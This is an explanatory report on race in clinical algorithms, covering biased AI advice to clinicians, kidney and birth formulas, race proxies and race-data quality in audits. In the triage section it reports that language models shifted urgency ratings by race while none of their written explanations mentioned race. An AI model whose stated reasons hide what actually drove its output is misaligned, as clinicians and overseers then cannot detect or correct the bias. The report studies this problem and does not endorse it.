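Biased predictions do little damage if clinicians ignore them. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested whether people do ignore them, with 438 clinicians and 516 other participants. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. They were told to choose the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

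Some participants got no advice. The rest got advice from a language model that the researchers had either left unbiased or trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag that the call carried a risk of violence. The table shows the results for clinicians.

| Advice | Odds of calling the police, African-American against Caucasian (95% interval) | Odds of calling the police when the advice pointed that way |
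|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | |
| Unbiased recommendation | 0.72 (0.50–1.04) | 2.74 times higher |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 2.82 times higher |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 (0.69–1.41) | 1.57 times higher |
| Biased flag | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | No clear effect (0.87) |

Clinicians followed biased recommendations about as readily as unbiased ones. Their medical training seems to have given them little protection, since the odds ratio for non-experts who saw biased recommendations was almost identical, at 1.55.

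Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep their original, unbiased judgment, but the evidence is mixed. The interval for biased flags runs up to 1.65, so the experiment can't rule out a racial gap as large as the one that biased recommendations produced. The last column is more convincing, since clinicians clearly followed biased recommendations but not biased flags. However, they also paid less attention to flags from the unbiased model, so softer wording may weaken good advice as well as bad.

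In this experiment, harm means a skewed decision about a fictional man. The experiment is still the strongest evidence for this link, because the researchers randomly assigned the bias and could see its effect. Wrong advice can also mislead clinicians when race isn't involved. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* cites research in which clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately with incorrect AI recommendations than with no advice.

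Clinicians can be biased before a model advises them. *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations* describes an experiment in which clinicians assessed either a White man or a Black woman. Their diagnoses were about equally accurate for both patients, but they recommended the immediate emergency evaluation that guidelines called for in 22% of responses for the man and 14% for the woman. Because the patients differed in both race and sex, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Adam and colleagues put race into the text of each summary and acknowledge that a name, voice or picture might have brought out biases that their method missed.

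Careful wording also can't help patients whom a model fails to flag. VA officials stress that a person reviews each REACH VET alert before anyone contacts the veteran. That review can catch false alarms, but it can't identify a veteran whose score was slightly too low to produce an alert. However, the VA also screens its patients for suicide risk in other ways.

### How changed care enters the next model

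Developers retrain models on newer records, and those records reflect decisions that the old model influenced. Whether this makes any bias grow with each round depends on how the clinic uses the predictions.

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 new patients from group A and 1,000 from group B every year. In each group, 10% have a disease that only a test can find, and the clinic can afford 1,000 tests. Because of gaps in old records, the first model assigns 550 tests to group A and 450 to group B. The tests find 55 cases in A and 45 in B, so the new records show a disease rate of 5.5% in A and 4.5% in B.

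| How the clinic assigns next year's tests | Tests, A / B | Cases found, A / B |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the recorded disease rates | 550 / 450 | 55 / 45 |
| All to the group with the higher recorded rate | 1,000 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| In proportion to cases found per test | 500 / 500 | 50 / 50 |

Under the first rule, the original error persists but doesn't grow. Under the second, a one-point gap in the records becomes a ten-point gap within a year, and the new data seem to confirm that group B doesn't get the disease. A threshold can have a similar effect. The third rule corrects the error because it accounts for who got tested, which a model trained only on diagnoses can't do.

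Feedback can also work in the opposite direction. If a model flags patients and the extra care helps them, fewer have the bad outcome, and a retrained model will underestimate the risk of similar patients. This could have happened with REACH VET. Its developers built the second version on records from 2016 to 2019, and for most of that time the VA was already contacting veterans flagged by the first version. If the first version favored White veterans, the outreach would have lowered their recorded suicide attempts the most.

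The effect is probably tiny. Flagged patients accounted for about 14.5% of suicide attempts and deaths, so preventing 5% of those would change the total by less than 1%. Harris and colleagues also expect the program to have minimal influence on their own accuracy figures. The case that retraining on race-shifted care causes harm still rests on argument and simulation.

### Race as a word in a note

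A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, receives race as a word in a sentence, such as "58-year-old Black man with chest pain", rather than as a field with a single coefficient. How that word affects the output depends on the text the model was trained on.

Early tests of models that are now several generations old found crude stereotypes. In 2023, Jesutofunmi Omiye and colleagues asked four commercial chatbots nine questions, five times each, and all four gave some answers based on discredited ideas about race. In 2024, Travis Zack and colleagues reported that GPT-4 exaggerated the link between certain diseases and race when asked to describe typical patients.

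After studying models' statements about race, researchers began testing whether a patient's race changes the models' decisions. They copy a case, change only the racial description, and compare the answers. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) did this with 120 emergency cases from the Boston hospital that also supplied the data for the admission network. It tested five models that hospitals can run on their own computers. The models rated each case's urgency on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 for patients who need immediate lifesaving care to 5 for those who can wait. The study first tested each model without discussion, comparing its ratings of the Black and White versions 1,440 times.

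| Model | Ratings that differed | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 |
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 |

Some of these differences are noise, because the models' output is partly random and the same text can get different ratings on two occasions. But noise should favor each version equally often. Across all five models, the Black version was rated more urgent 462 times and the White version 112 times, an excess of 350, or about 5% of all comparisons.

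The researchers then had five copies of a model discuss each case and agree on a rating. They arranged the discussion in four ways and ran each combination of model and arrangement three times, for 60 runs in total. The average rating was more urgent for the Black versions in 57 runs and showed no difference in the other three.

The figure "57 of 60" counts runs, not patients. The average gap for each combination was only 0.019 to 0.069 of a level, equivalent to moving two to eight of the 120 cases up by one level. Because the runs all reused those 120 cases, they are much weaker evidence than 60 independent experiments would be. The agreement among five different models is more persuasive than the number of runs.

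Telling the model to be fair at the final step, or deleting every racial word before that step, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 of a level. By then, the earlier ratings already contained the difference. Asking every copy to correct its own bias made the gap larger in 17 of 20 combinations.

The models' explanations did not reveal the influence of race either. In a separate run, two of the models had to give reasons for their ratings. The final ratings differed between the two versions in 62 of 720 pairs, and none of the 1,983 explanations for those pairs mentioned race. A clinician reading them would see no sign that race had affected the ratings, whereas an explanation screen for a regression might overstate its role.

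*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on children's emergency cases. The researchers added one fact at a time, such as race, language, insurance or how the child arrived, and told the models to ignore such facts. One general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, still changed its triage rating 16.0% of the time. Further training on triage cases reduced this to 5.3%. Larger models and models built for medicine were not reliably less likely to change their ratings.

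These percentages combine the effects of all the added facts, so they don't isolate the effect of race. The baseline is also a case with nothing added, and any extra sentence might change a rating. Comparing a Black version with a White version, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids this problem. Both teams studied downloadable models, and the leading commercial systems may behave differently.

### Is a more urgent rating better care?

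Wang and colleagues call the difference in ratings a harm, even though the Black versions were rated more urgent and patients with more urgent ratings see a doctor sooner. They argue that care should depend on what a patient needs, and that unnecessary urgency exposes people to needless tests and admissions and makes others wait longer.

For half of the cases, the researchers could check the models' ratings against the hospital's rating from the original visit. The models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the hospital had, so the higher urgency given to the Black version of a case brought it slightly closer to the hospital's rating in four of the five models. But when a model rated a case as *more* urgent than the hospital had, it was nearly always the Black version, by margins ranging from 7–0 to 14–2. Depending on the comparison, the shift looks like a small correction or an overreaction.

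The hospital's rating may itself be wrong. Aljohani and colleagues cite several studies that found racial differences in how emergency departments rate patients. If nurses underrate Black patients, a model that matches their ratings repeats the mistake. Outcomes would be a better standard, but they don't exist for a hypothetical Black version of a White patient.

These results could have several causes. The models may have learned that Black Americans have higher rates of some serious diseases, or absorbed the stereotype that Black patients are generally sicker. Their developers may also have trained them to be cautious about neglecting disadvantaged groups. Wang and colleagues are right that the ratings should match when two charts are identical and complete. The case for identical ratings is weaker if charts tend to leave out more about Black patients' illnesses, as they may with family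 histories of cancer, because a patient's race could then provide some real information.

Race had the opposite effect in the Boston admission network, which was trained on the hospital's own decisions. A hospital that used both kinds of model could have one moving Black patients up the queue and the other predicting that they would go home.

### How doctors write about race

Wang and colleagues built their test cases from structured data such as vital signs, so the cases did not contain doctors' own descriptions of patients. Real notes contain these descriptions, which vary by race. In a 2022 study of about 40,000 notes from a Chicago medical center, Michael Sun and colleagues found that Black patients' odds of having at least one negative description in their notes, such as "noncompliant" or "agitated", were 2.5 times those of White patients, after adjusting for other characteristics.

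A language model may recommend less intensive treatment for a patient described as "noncompliant" because the word suggests the patient won't stick to it. Changing "Black" to "White" in the same note would not reveal this, because "noncompliant" appears in both versions. A model could therefore pass that test and still treat Black patients worse. Here too, harm to patients has been argued but not shown.

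Doctors are also inconsistent about when they mention race. In 2021, John Balderston and colleagues found that clinicians at one hospital included it in the opening line of a note more often for Black patients than for White patients. This inconsistency can lead a model to give mentions of race a misleading weight, much as blanks in the race field do.

Suppose 10% of a hospital's 2,000 Black patients and 10% of its 8,000 White patients are severely ill. In their notes, doctors never mention that a patient is White. They mention that a patient is Black in 70% of severe cases, perhaps because they write longer notes for sicker patients, and in 30% of the others. The word "Black" then appears in 680 patients' notes, and 140 of those patients, or 20.6%, are severely ill. Of the patients whose notes don't mention race, 9.2% are severely ill. A model trained on these notes would associate the word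 "Black" with more than twice the chance of severe illness, even though severe illness is equally common in both groups.

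## Does removing race from the model help?

Removing race from a model has helped some patients and would probably harm others. When American hospitals dropped race from the standard kidney function formula and restored the waiting time Black patients had lost because of it, more Black patients received transplants. But when researchers left race out of a model that predicts whether colorectal cancer will return, the model missed somewhat more recurrences among Hispanic patients.

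A *race correction* is a term in a clinical formula that changes the result according to the patient's race. Whether removing one helps depends mostly on why race predicted the outcome and on what doctors do with the result.

### The kidney formula

Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. The estimate, called eGFR, is roughly how many milliliters of blood the kidneys filter each minute, so a lower number means worse disease. In the research behind the older formulas, Black participants had better kidney function on average than other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. The developers therefore multiplied every Black patient's result by a constant, which raised it by 16% to 21% (Oza, 2026, *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*). A common explanation was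 that Black people have more muscle, which produces creatinine, but the evidence for this was weak.

The table gives the eGFR of a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.8 milligrams per deciliter.

| Formula | Recorded as Black | Recorded as any other race |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 20.2 | 17.4 |
| 2021, without race | 18.5 | 18.5 |

American patients who are not yet on dialysis start accumulating waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR falls to about 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. Under the 2009 formula, this man would qualify if he were recorded as White, but if he were recorded as Black, he would have to wait until his kidneys got worse.

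The national transplant network banned race-based eGFR calculations in July 2022. In January 2023 it required hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black candidates already on the list, according to Durham (2025). Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues compared transplant rates before and after the 2023 rule among 181,314 candidates, 31.1% of them Black. HealthDay reports that 21,119 candidates had received a correction by June 2025. Boston Medical Center, whose researchers took part in the study, reports that corrected candidates were credited with an average of 1.7 more years of waiting time, and that the rule was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. Lapid reports in Reuters that transplant rates did not change significantly for other groups.

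This is good evidence that restoring lost waiting time helped Black patients get kidneys. It doesn't isolate the effect of the new formula, because someone who joins the list today has no lost time to recover.

Simple counts are weaker evidence. AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* reports that 721 patients in the Philadelphia area moved onto or up the transplant list after 12 health systems changed formulas. Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) reports that 63 of them received a kidney in 2023. Some of the 63 would probably have received one anyway.

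An analysis described by CU Anschutz found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received a waiting-time correction in the first year. Some of the other candidates would not have qualified earlier under the new formula, but missing records also kept patients from getting a correction. At the hospital in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 109 of the 274 eligible Black patients received a correction and gained an average of 2.7 years. Another 104 had no laboratory results on file to prove when they would have qualified.

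### Is the new kidney formula more accurate?

Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the 2021 formula, compared several versions with direct measurements of kidney function. The table shows the median error in milliliters per minute.

| Formula | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the race multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
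| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

For Black participants, the new formula's typical error is about as large as the old one's but in the opposite direction. For everyone else, the new formula is less accurate. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the estimate is used for. A transplant candidate benefits from a slightly low estimate of kidney function because waiting time starts earlier. A cancer patient might not benefit, since doctors reduce or withhold some drugs when kidney function seems low.

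In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organizations nevertheless called for race-free estimates in medication decisions. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that adoption has been uneven even for the basic formula.

Measuring a second blood marker, cystatin C, largely avoids the trade-off. Inker and colleagues also tested a race-free formula that uses both creatinine and cystatin C. It was more accurate than the race-free formula with creatinine alone, and its errors differed less between Black and other participants.

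### The birth calculator

Another well-known race correction was in a calculator that estimated a woman's chance of giving birth vaginally after an earlier cesarean. The 2007 version was a logistic regression that subtracted 0.671 from the score if she was Black and 0.680 if she was Hispanic. For a 30-year-old with a body mass index of 25, no earlier vaginal birth and a first cesarean for a reason unlikely to recur, it gave a 75% chance of success if she was White and 60% if she was Black or Hispanic. A doctor who saw the lower figure might recommend another cesarean, which carries the risks of surgery and can complicate later pregnancies.

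The correction was based on data in which Black and Hispanic women had fewer successful vaginal births. But doctors decide when to stop a labor and operate, so whether a vaginal birth succeeds depends partly on their decisions. Darshali Vyas and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that marital status and insurance had also predicted success in the original research, but of these three factors, the developers had put only race in the calculator. In 2021, the developers released a version without race that adds treated high blood pressure as an input.

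There is little evidence on how this change affected patients. According to the Digital Medicine Society, hospitals in a New York coalition reported that they had hardly used the calculator, although race often influenced how their doctors advised women. If so, removing race from the calculator would have changed little at those hospitals.

### Which formulas still use race?

More and more institutions and specialties are giving up tools that rely on race, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that by May 2026, medical societies had removed race from the main equations for lung function and cardiovascular risk. Two societies refused to remove it from their calculators for chest surgery risk and bone fracture risk, arguing that the loss of accuracy would fall unfairly on underserved groups.

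One race-corrected equation still in use estimates the risk that a patient admitted with heart failure will die in hospital. It gives a Black patient a lower risk than an otherwise identical patient of another race, which could lead doctors to treat the Black patient less urgently. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* compared this equation with new models that did not use race, on 37,008 hospital stays at Stanford. The new models had a higher AUROC in every racial group. This comparison can't isolate the effect of removing race, because the new models also had more inputs and were trained on data from earlier Stanford patients. It does show that models can rank patients by risk better than the old equation without using race. At the thresholds tested, though, both the old equation and the new models missed more than 95% of deaths.

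### Other inputs that reveal race

The rest of a patient's record still contains information about race after the race column is deleted. Researchers have tested this by training models to predict patients' race from other data.

| Data used to predict race | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Chest and other X-rays | 0.91–0.99 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.87–0.96 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Vital signs, Black or White | 0.74 |
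| Vital signs, Hispanic or White | 0.67 |
| Names and addresses | 0.89 |
| Names, addresses and over 1,000 other inputs | 0.91 |

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that models can identify a patient's race from X-rays, which radiologists generally can't do. The researchers could not find out how the models did it. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65. In most cases, a model could identify race almost as well from one-ninth of the image as from the whole.

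The researchers trained these models to predict race. A model trained to find pneumonia could pick up the same information, but the study doesn't show that the model would use it.

In *Bias in vital signs?* (2025), Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues matched 844 Black and 844 White intensive-care patients by age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. The most informative input was the reading from a pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger. Skin color affects these readings. The median reading was 99% for Black patients and 98% for White patients, while direct blood measurements were almost the same (97.6% and 97.4%). A model without race would treat equal readings the same, although a Black patient's true oxygen level may be lower. Race could help a model correct for this, but it is a crude stand-in for skin color, and a more accurate oximeter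 would be a better solution.

The largest test, *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* (Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues, 2023), started with the primary-care records of 7.7 million patients and analyzed the 5.18 million who had a usable race entry and met its other criteria. Labeling every patient White would have been correct for 75.5% of them. A model that used only probabilities based on names and addresses identified the recorded race of 88.1%. Adding diagnoses, procedures, insurance, vital signs and other information raised this to only 89.2%.

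With names and addresses, the model correctly classified 96% of White patients and 84% of Hispanic patients, but only 40% of Black patients and under 4% of American Indian and Alaska Native patients. Models without names or addresses all did worse than the model that used only names and addresses. Cheng and colleagues conclude that fears that large datasets reveal everyone's race are exaggerated, at least in primary care.

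That conclusion is more reassuring about identifying individuals than about predictions for groups. Even without race as an input, the Boston admission network predicted about two-thirds of the gap between Black and White patients.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

The care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race as an input. It predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year, and hospitals automatically enrolled patients with the top 3% of scores in a program that offered extra help, such as dedicated nurses.

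Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. At the score for automatic enrollment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above that score, but would have made up 46.5% if equally sick patients had received equal priority.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a standard accuracy check would not have revealed the problem. Ladin and colleagues call this *label bias*, meaning that the outcome a model learns to predict differs from the one that matters, and differs more in some groups than in others. Adding race to such a model can make the bias worse by helping the model predict the false difference between groups more accurately.

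Obermeyer and colleagues addressed the problem by working with the manufacturer to change the model's outcome to a combination of cost and chronic illness. Black patients had been sicker than white patients with the same score, and the change reduced this gap by 84%. The researchers could measure the gap only because they had the patients' race.

### When leaving race out makes errors less equal

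In 2023, Sara Khor and colleagues tested the opposite case with records of 4,230 colorectal-cancer patients treated at Kaiser Permanente in Southern California. They built four models to predict whether and when the cancer would come back. The first ignored race, the second used it as an input, the third let race change the weights of the clinical inputs, and the fourth was trained separately for each group.

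Kennedy reports in *Omitting Race, Ethnicity from Risk Models May Lead to Health Disparities* that the model without race had worse calibration and missed more recurrences in minority groups than in White patients. Adding race as a simple input made several measures more equal. The more elaborate models did not help further, perhaps because some groups were too small.

| Share of recurrences missed | Hispanic patients | White patients |
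|---|---|---|
| Without race | 12.0% | 3.1% |
| With race | 9.2% | 7.9% |

Including race shrank the gap in missed recurrences between Hispanic and White patients from 8.9 to 1.3 percentage points, but more than half of the change came from missing more recurrences among White patients. The improvement for Hispanic patients was 2.8 points, well within the margin of error. The study is reasonable evidence that ignoring race can make error rates less equal, but weaker evidence that including it helps minority patients much.

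The argument for keeping race is clearer in diabetes. Ladin and colleagues describe models built from the records of 1.1 million Americans with prediabetes. The model without race underestimated Black patients' risk. If a health system offered a diet and exercise program to the quarter of patients at highest predicted risk, Black patients would make up 31% of that group without race in the model and 51% with it.

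Label bias probably makes the recorded difference in risk too small here, although in principle it could create a difference where none exists. Doctors tend to underdiagnose disease in disadvantaged groups, so the true risk for Black patients may be even higher than the recorded risk. The case for using race is similar when family histories are less complete for Black patients.

### Lung function and three kinds of fairness

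People who want to "remove race" from lung testing may have conflicting aims. The equations published in 2012 gave separate figures for how much air healthy people in four groups (White, Black and two Asian groups) should breathe out. The American and European lung societies now recommend the GLI-Global equation, which averages the four groups with equal weight.

Suppose healthy people of a certain age, sex and height breathe out an average of 3.5 liters in group A and 3.0 liters in group B. A race-averaged equation predicts 3.3 liters for everyone. One patient from each group breathes out 2.7 liters. The table shows each result as a percentage of the expected amount.

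| Equation | Patient from A | Patient from B | Average healthy person, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each group | 77% | 90% | 100% / 100% |
| Averaged | 82% | 82% | 106% / 91% |

Although the averaged equation doesn't use race, it gives healthy members of group B lower scores on average than healthy members of group A. The separate equations use race and produce scores that are independent of it.

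The remaining aim is *sufficiency*, which means that a given score should correspond to the same risk for everyone. Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite several studies in which Black and White people who breathed out the same amount of air had about the same risk of death. If that is right, the two patients above have similar risks. The averaged equation gives them the same score, while the separate equations give the patient from B a healthier one.

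If two racial groups have different overall risks, no score can be both independent of race (distributed the same way in both groups) and sufficient (each score corresponds to the same risk in both groups). If a score had both properties, the groups' overall risks would have to be equal.

Adibi and Sadatsafavi consider sufficiency appropriate for medical care, which seems right, since doctors want to know how sick a patient is. It is harder to decide what is appropriate for employment. A fire department that required a score of 85% would reject the patient from B under the averaged equation and accept them under the separate one. In 1978, American regulators required a race adjustment in lung tests for cotton workers to protect Black applicants from exclusion.

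Averaging also involves a hidden assumption about what causes the gap between Black and White values. For Black adults, GLI-Global's expected values are 62% of the way from the old Black values to the old White ones, which would be the right adjustment if 62% of the gap came from harmful conditions such as pollution and poverty. Earlier research by Adibi, Sadatsafavi and others attributed 26.3% of the gap to social conditions. The true share could be higher, because when exposures are measured badly, too much of the gap is attributed to race.

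Predicting deaths better doesn't show that an equation is right. For death within ten years, the AUROC was 0.604 with the race-specific equation and 0.640 with GLI-Global. It was 0.787 with a deliberately absurd equation that used the same expected amount of exhaled air for everyone, whatever their age, height or sex. That equation probably did best because it ignored age, and older people breathe out less air and are more likely to die.

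### Training with race, then setting it to zero

A compromise is to include race while training the model and then remove its contribution from the predictions. This is meant to keep other inputs from gaining the weight that race would have had. Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a version of this method in 2011 for statistical profiling in general.

In the earlier example with race and a neighborhood score, both inputs have a true weight of 0.5, and the actual gap between the two groups' average outcomes is 1.8 points.

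| Method | Weight of neighborhood | Gap between groups' average predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Keep race | 0.5 | 1.80 |
| Remove race and retrain | 0.9 | 1.44 |
| Train with race, then set it to zero | 0.5 | 0.80 |

Setting the weight to zero after training keeps only the difference that neighborhood itself accounts for.

Whether it is better to set the race term to zero or retrain the model without race depends on what the term represents. If it reflects a false difference, for example because doctors record one group's illnesses less often, setting it to zero removes the error, while retraining would preserve much of it. If it reflects a real difference in risk, setting it to zero makes predictions wrong by an average of 0.5 points in each group, compared with 0.18 after retraining. Inker and colleagues likewise found that deleting the race multiplier from the old kidney formula led to a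 larger error for Black participants than refitting the formula without race.

The meaning of "zero weight" for race also depends on how the model is built. In a model with one-hot encoding and "White" as the reference category, setting every race coefficient to zero treats all patients as White. In a neural network, race has no single coefficient, so developers have to calculate each patient's prediction for every possible race and average the results.

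Setting the race term to zero can't correct the other inputs or the outcome. In the care-management algorithm, past spending already reflected Black patients' poorer access to care. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a race term would probably have been small, and setting it to zero would have changed little.

Errors in race records also make the method less effective. If clerks randomly misrecord 10% of each group in the example, the weight of recorded race falls from 0.5 to 0.24 and the weight of the neighborhood score rises to 0.74. Setting race to zero then leaves a gap of 1.19 points instead of 0.80, because some of the effect of race has moved to the neighborhood score.

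### Old corrections in new training data

Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026) argue in *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence* that the obvious way of removing race fails in four common situations: when a model uses race directly, when it infers race from other inputs, when developers have trained a separate model for each race, and when an input already contains a race correction.

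A model that leaves out race can still depend on it through another input, which is easy to miss. Suppose a hospital trains a model on records from 2015, when it still used the old kidney formula, and the developers leave out race but include eGFR. A Black patient's eGFR is 16% higher than that of a White patient with the same creatinine, age and sex, so the model still treats them differently. When the hospital switches to the new formula, Black patients' values fall and other patients' values rise slightly, and the model's weights no longer match its inputs.

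Developers could avoid this by recalculating eGFR from the original creatinine results. If the hospital kept only the eGFR, they would have to divide Black patients' values by the old multiplier. That requires knowing whom the laboratory had treated as Black at the time, so a model that excludes race could still depend on an old race field.

Abdalla and colleagues want developers to trace how race entered the data, involve a wider range of people in the design and make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. They do not conclude that race corrections should stay. Their argument is mainly about method, and they don't estimate how often simply removing race fails in practice.

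### When should a model keep race?

Ladin and colleagues' panel agreed on 31 principles and recommendations, each supported by at least 75% of its voting members. It opposed using race by default, because doing so can encourage false beliefs about biology and undermine patients' trust. But it rejected a general ban and set different conditions for two kinds of decision.

One kind of prediction helps a doctor and patient weigh a treatment's benefits against its harms. A man deciding on a prostate biopsy needs an accurate risk estimate, since one that is too high or too low can harm him. The panel would allow race here only if it adds something that other obtainable information doesn't, and its effect is statistically robust and large enough to change some patients' decisions.

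In the other kind, a health system rations something that patients want, such as a transplant or a scarce drug. Each patient then benefits from a higher priority, even if the prediction behind it is inaccurate. The panel says the choice to include race should depend mainly on whether doing so reduces disparities.

These conditions are sensible, but they leave much to judgment. The panel doesn't say how large an improvement has to be, and it acknowledges research in which including race made predictions considerably more accurate but brought only modest clinical benefits. It also recommends testing calibration in each racial group after removing race, and complains that developers of some revised formulas have not shown such calibration.

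Patients seem more willing than many medical societies to accept race in a model. In Adibi and Sadatsafavi's survey of 994 adults in 43 countries, 75.3% were comfortable with race or ethnicity as a predictor, but only 47.1% with a postal code. Replacing race with a measure of neighborhood poverty may therefore not win patients' trust. Between 22.1% and 42.9% of respondents, depending on the algorithm, did not feel represented by its racial categories.

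### If the race field is unreliable

Unreliable race records strengthen the case against a race correction. Under the old kidney formula, recording a patient as "Black" rather than "White" changed the result by at least 16%, and a person with one Black and one White parent could get either result. The 2021 formula doesn't use race, so the recorded race doesn't affect the result.

Inconsistent records also weaken the case for keeping race in a risk model. Suppose that, with the same other inputs, the risk of diabetes is 13.5% for Black patients and 10% for everyone else, and that 15% of patients are Black. A model without race predicts about 10.5% for all of them. A model with race correctly predicts 13.5% for a Black patient recorded as Black, but it predicts 10% for a Black patient recorded as White, which is less accurate than the 10.5% from the model without race. Ladin and colleagues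 recommend defining race the same way when developers train a model and when doctors use it, and warn that inconsistent recording can make race a less useful predictor.

But removing race from a model doesn't end the need for accurate race records. GLI-Global has no race input, yet its developers used race labels to give the four groups equal weight. Investigators supplied some of those labels by assigning everyone at a study site to the same group. Hospitals also had to identify the Black candidates on their transplant lists before correcting those candidates' waiting times, so they could have overlooked someone whose race was recorded wrongly or not at all.

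Bad records can also make a race-free model look fairer than it is. In the hypothetical hospital described earlier, the risk of a complication is 20% for the minority and 10% for the majority. A model with no useful inputs would predict 11% for everyone, underestimating the minority's risk by nine percentage points. An audit based on records with the random errors from that example would find an underestimate of only 7.2 points.

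## How can race be recorded, checked and disclosed better?

Hospitals can prevent many bad race entries by letting patients record their own race, and developers can measure how much a model depends on the bad entries that remain. None of the main American rules on race in medical software requires the entries to be correct. The EU's AI Act will require training data to be as free of errors as possible, but lawmakers have postponed that duty until at least December 2027.

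### Asking patients directly

Tsalidis and colleagues list best practices for collecting race data. Patients should report their own race, if possible in a questionnaire before the visit, and staff should follow up with anyone who leaves the question blank. Staff should also explain why the hospital is asking, for example to monitor the quality of care. If a patient doesn't want to discuss race with a clerk, a doctor or nurse can ask instead.

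| Measure | What it can prevent | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report before the visit | Guesses from a patient's name or appearance | Software that accepts only one race; emergency patients who can't answer |
| Staff training and scripts | Clerks skipping the question or recording a refusal to avoid awkwardness | Wrong entries already on file |
| A stated reason for asking | Refusals by patients who distrust the question | Staff who never ask |
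| A record of who made each entry, and when | Analysts mistaking a clerk's guess for the patient's answer | The guess itself |

There is little evidence on how well these measures work. Tsalidis and colleagues give no figures for the effect of staff training, and they know of no public training program that a hospital could adopt as is. The evidence for self-report is slightly better. In the New York City system described earlier, most patients who recorded their own race gave a usable answer, though patients who didn't take part might have been less willing to give one.

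The source of each entry may be the most useful item in the table for developers. They could use it to train a model only on self-reported entries, or to test whether "Black" has the same weight when a patient chose it as when a clerk did. Most current records don't allow either use.

Better race data also has drawbacks. A detailed category can identify someone who belongs to a small group, especially when combined with age and clinic. Researchers often protect such people by withholding small counts, which leaves the smallest groups out of published audits. Using the data for a new purpose can also damage trust. If a hospital tells patients it is recording their race to monitor quality, and a developer later uses the answers to decide who gets a phone call, the patients have good reason to feel misled.

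### Why audits need accurate race data

At the hypothetical hospital described earlier, random errors in the race field made a model that doesn't use race look fairer than it was. Recording errors that correlate with the model's mistakes can even reverse an audit's result. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, 800 in group A and 200 in group B. A model misses 220 patients in A (27.5%) and 80 in B (40%).

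| Race entries | Missed, A | Missed, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 27.5% | 40.0% | 12.5 points |
| 20% of B recorded as A, and 5% of A as B, at random | 28.1% | 37.5% | 9.4 points |
| Half of B's missed patients left blank | 27.5% | 25.0% | −2.5 points |
| Half of B's missed patients recorded as A | 31.0% | 25.0% | −6.0 points |

In the last two rows, an auditor would wrongly conclude that the model works better for group B. This could happen if patients whom the model misses get less follow-up care, because staff then have fewer chances to fill in or correct their recorded race.

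### When race arrives late

An audit can also go wrong if someone runs it before patients' race is recorded. Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, studied 5,310,700 adults from more than 1,000 American primary-care practices. All of them eventually had a race on file, but it was recorded late for 73.6% and at least 60 days late for over half.

The researchers then reconstructed the data an analyst would have seen at different times. They took 1.78 million patients from the first quarter of 2018 and kept their health data fixed while the race entries filled in. Right after the quarter ended, only 59% of these patients had a recorded race. The table compares results from that point with results from the complete race data.

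| Outcome | Average error in a group's rate | Average error in the gap between two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Blood-sugar (HbA1c) test | 4.8 points | 1.3 points |
| Electrocardiogram | 3.9 points | 2.1 points |
| Hypertension | 1.5 points | 1.1 points |
| Depression screening | 1.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Depression | 0.9 points | 0.6 points |
| Diabetes | 0.8 points | 0.6 points |

Nearly all the early rates were too low, because patients whose race was recorded late had more visits and more illness. The gap between two groups is still about right when both rates are too low by similar amounts, but sometimes the amounts differed. The early electrocardiogram rate was 5.0 points too low for Asian and Pacific Islander patients and 1.1 points too low for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, so the gap between them was off by almost four points.

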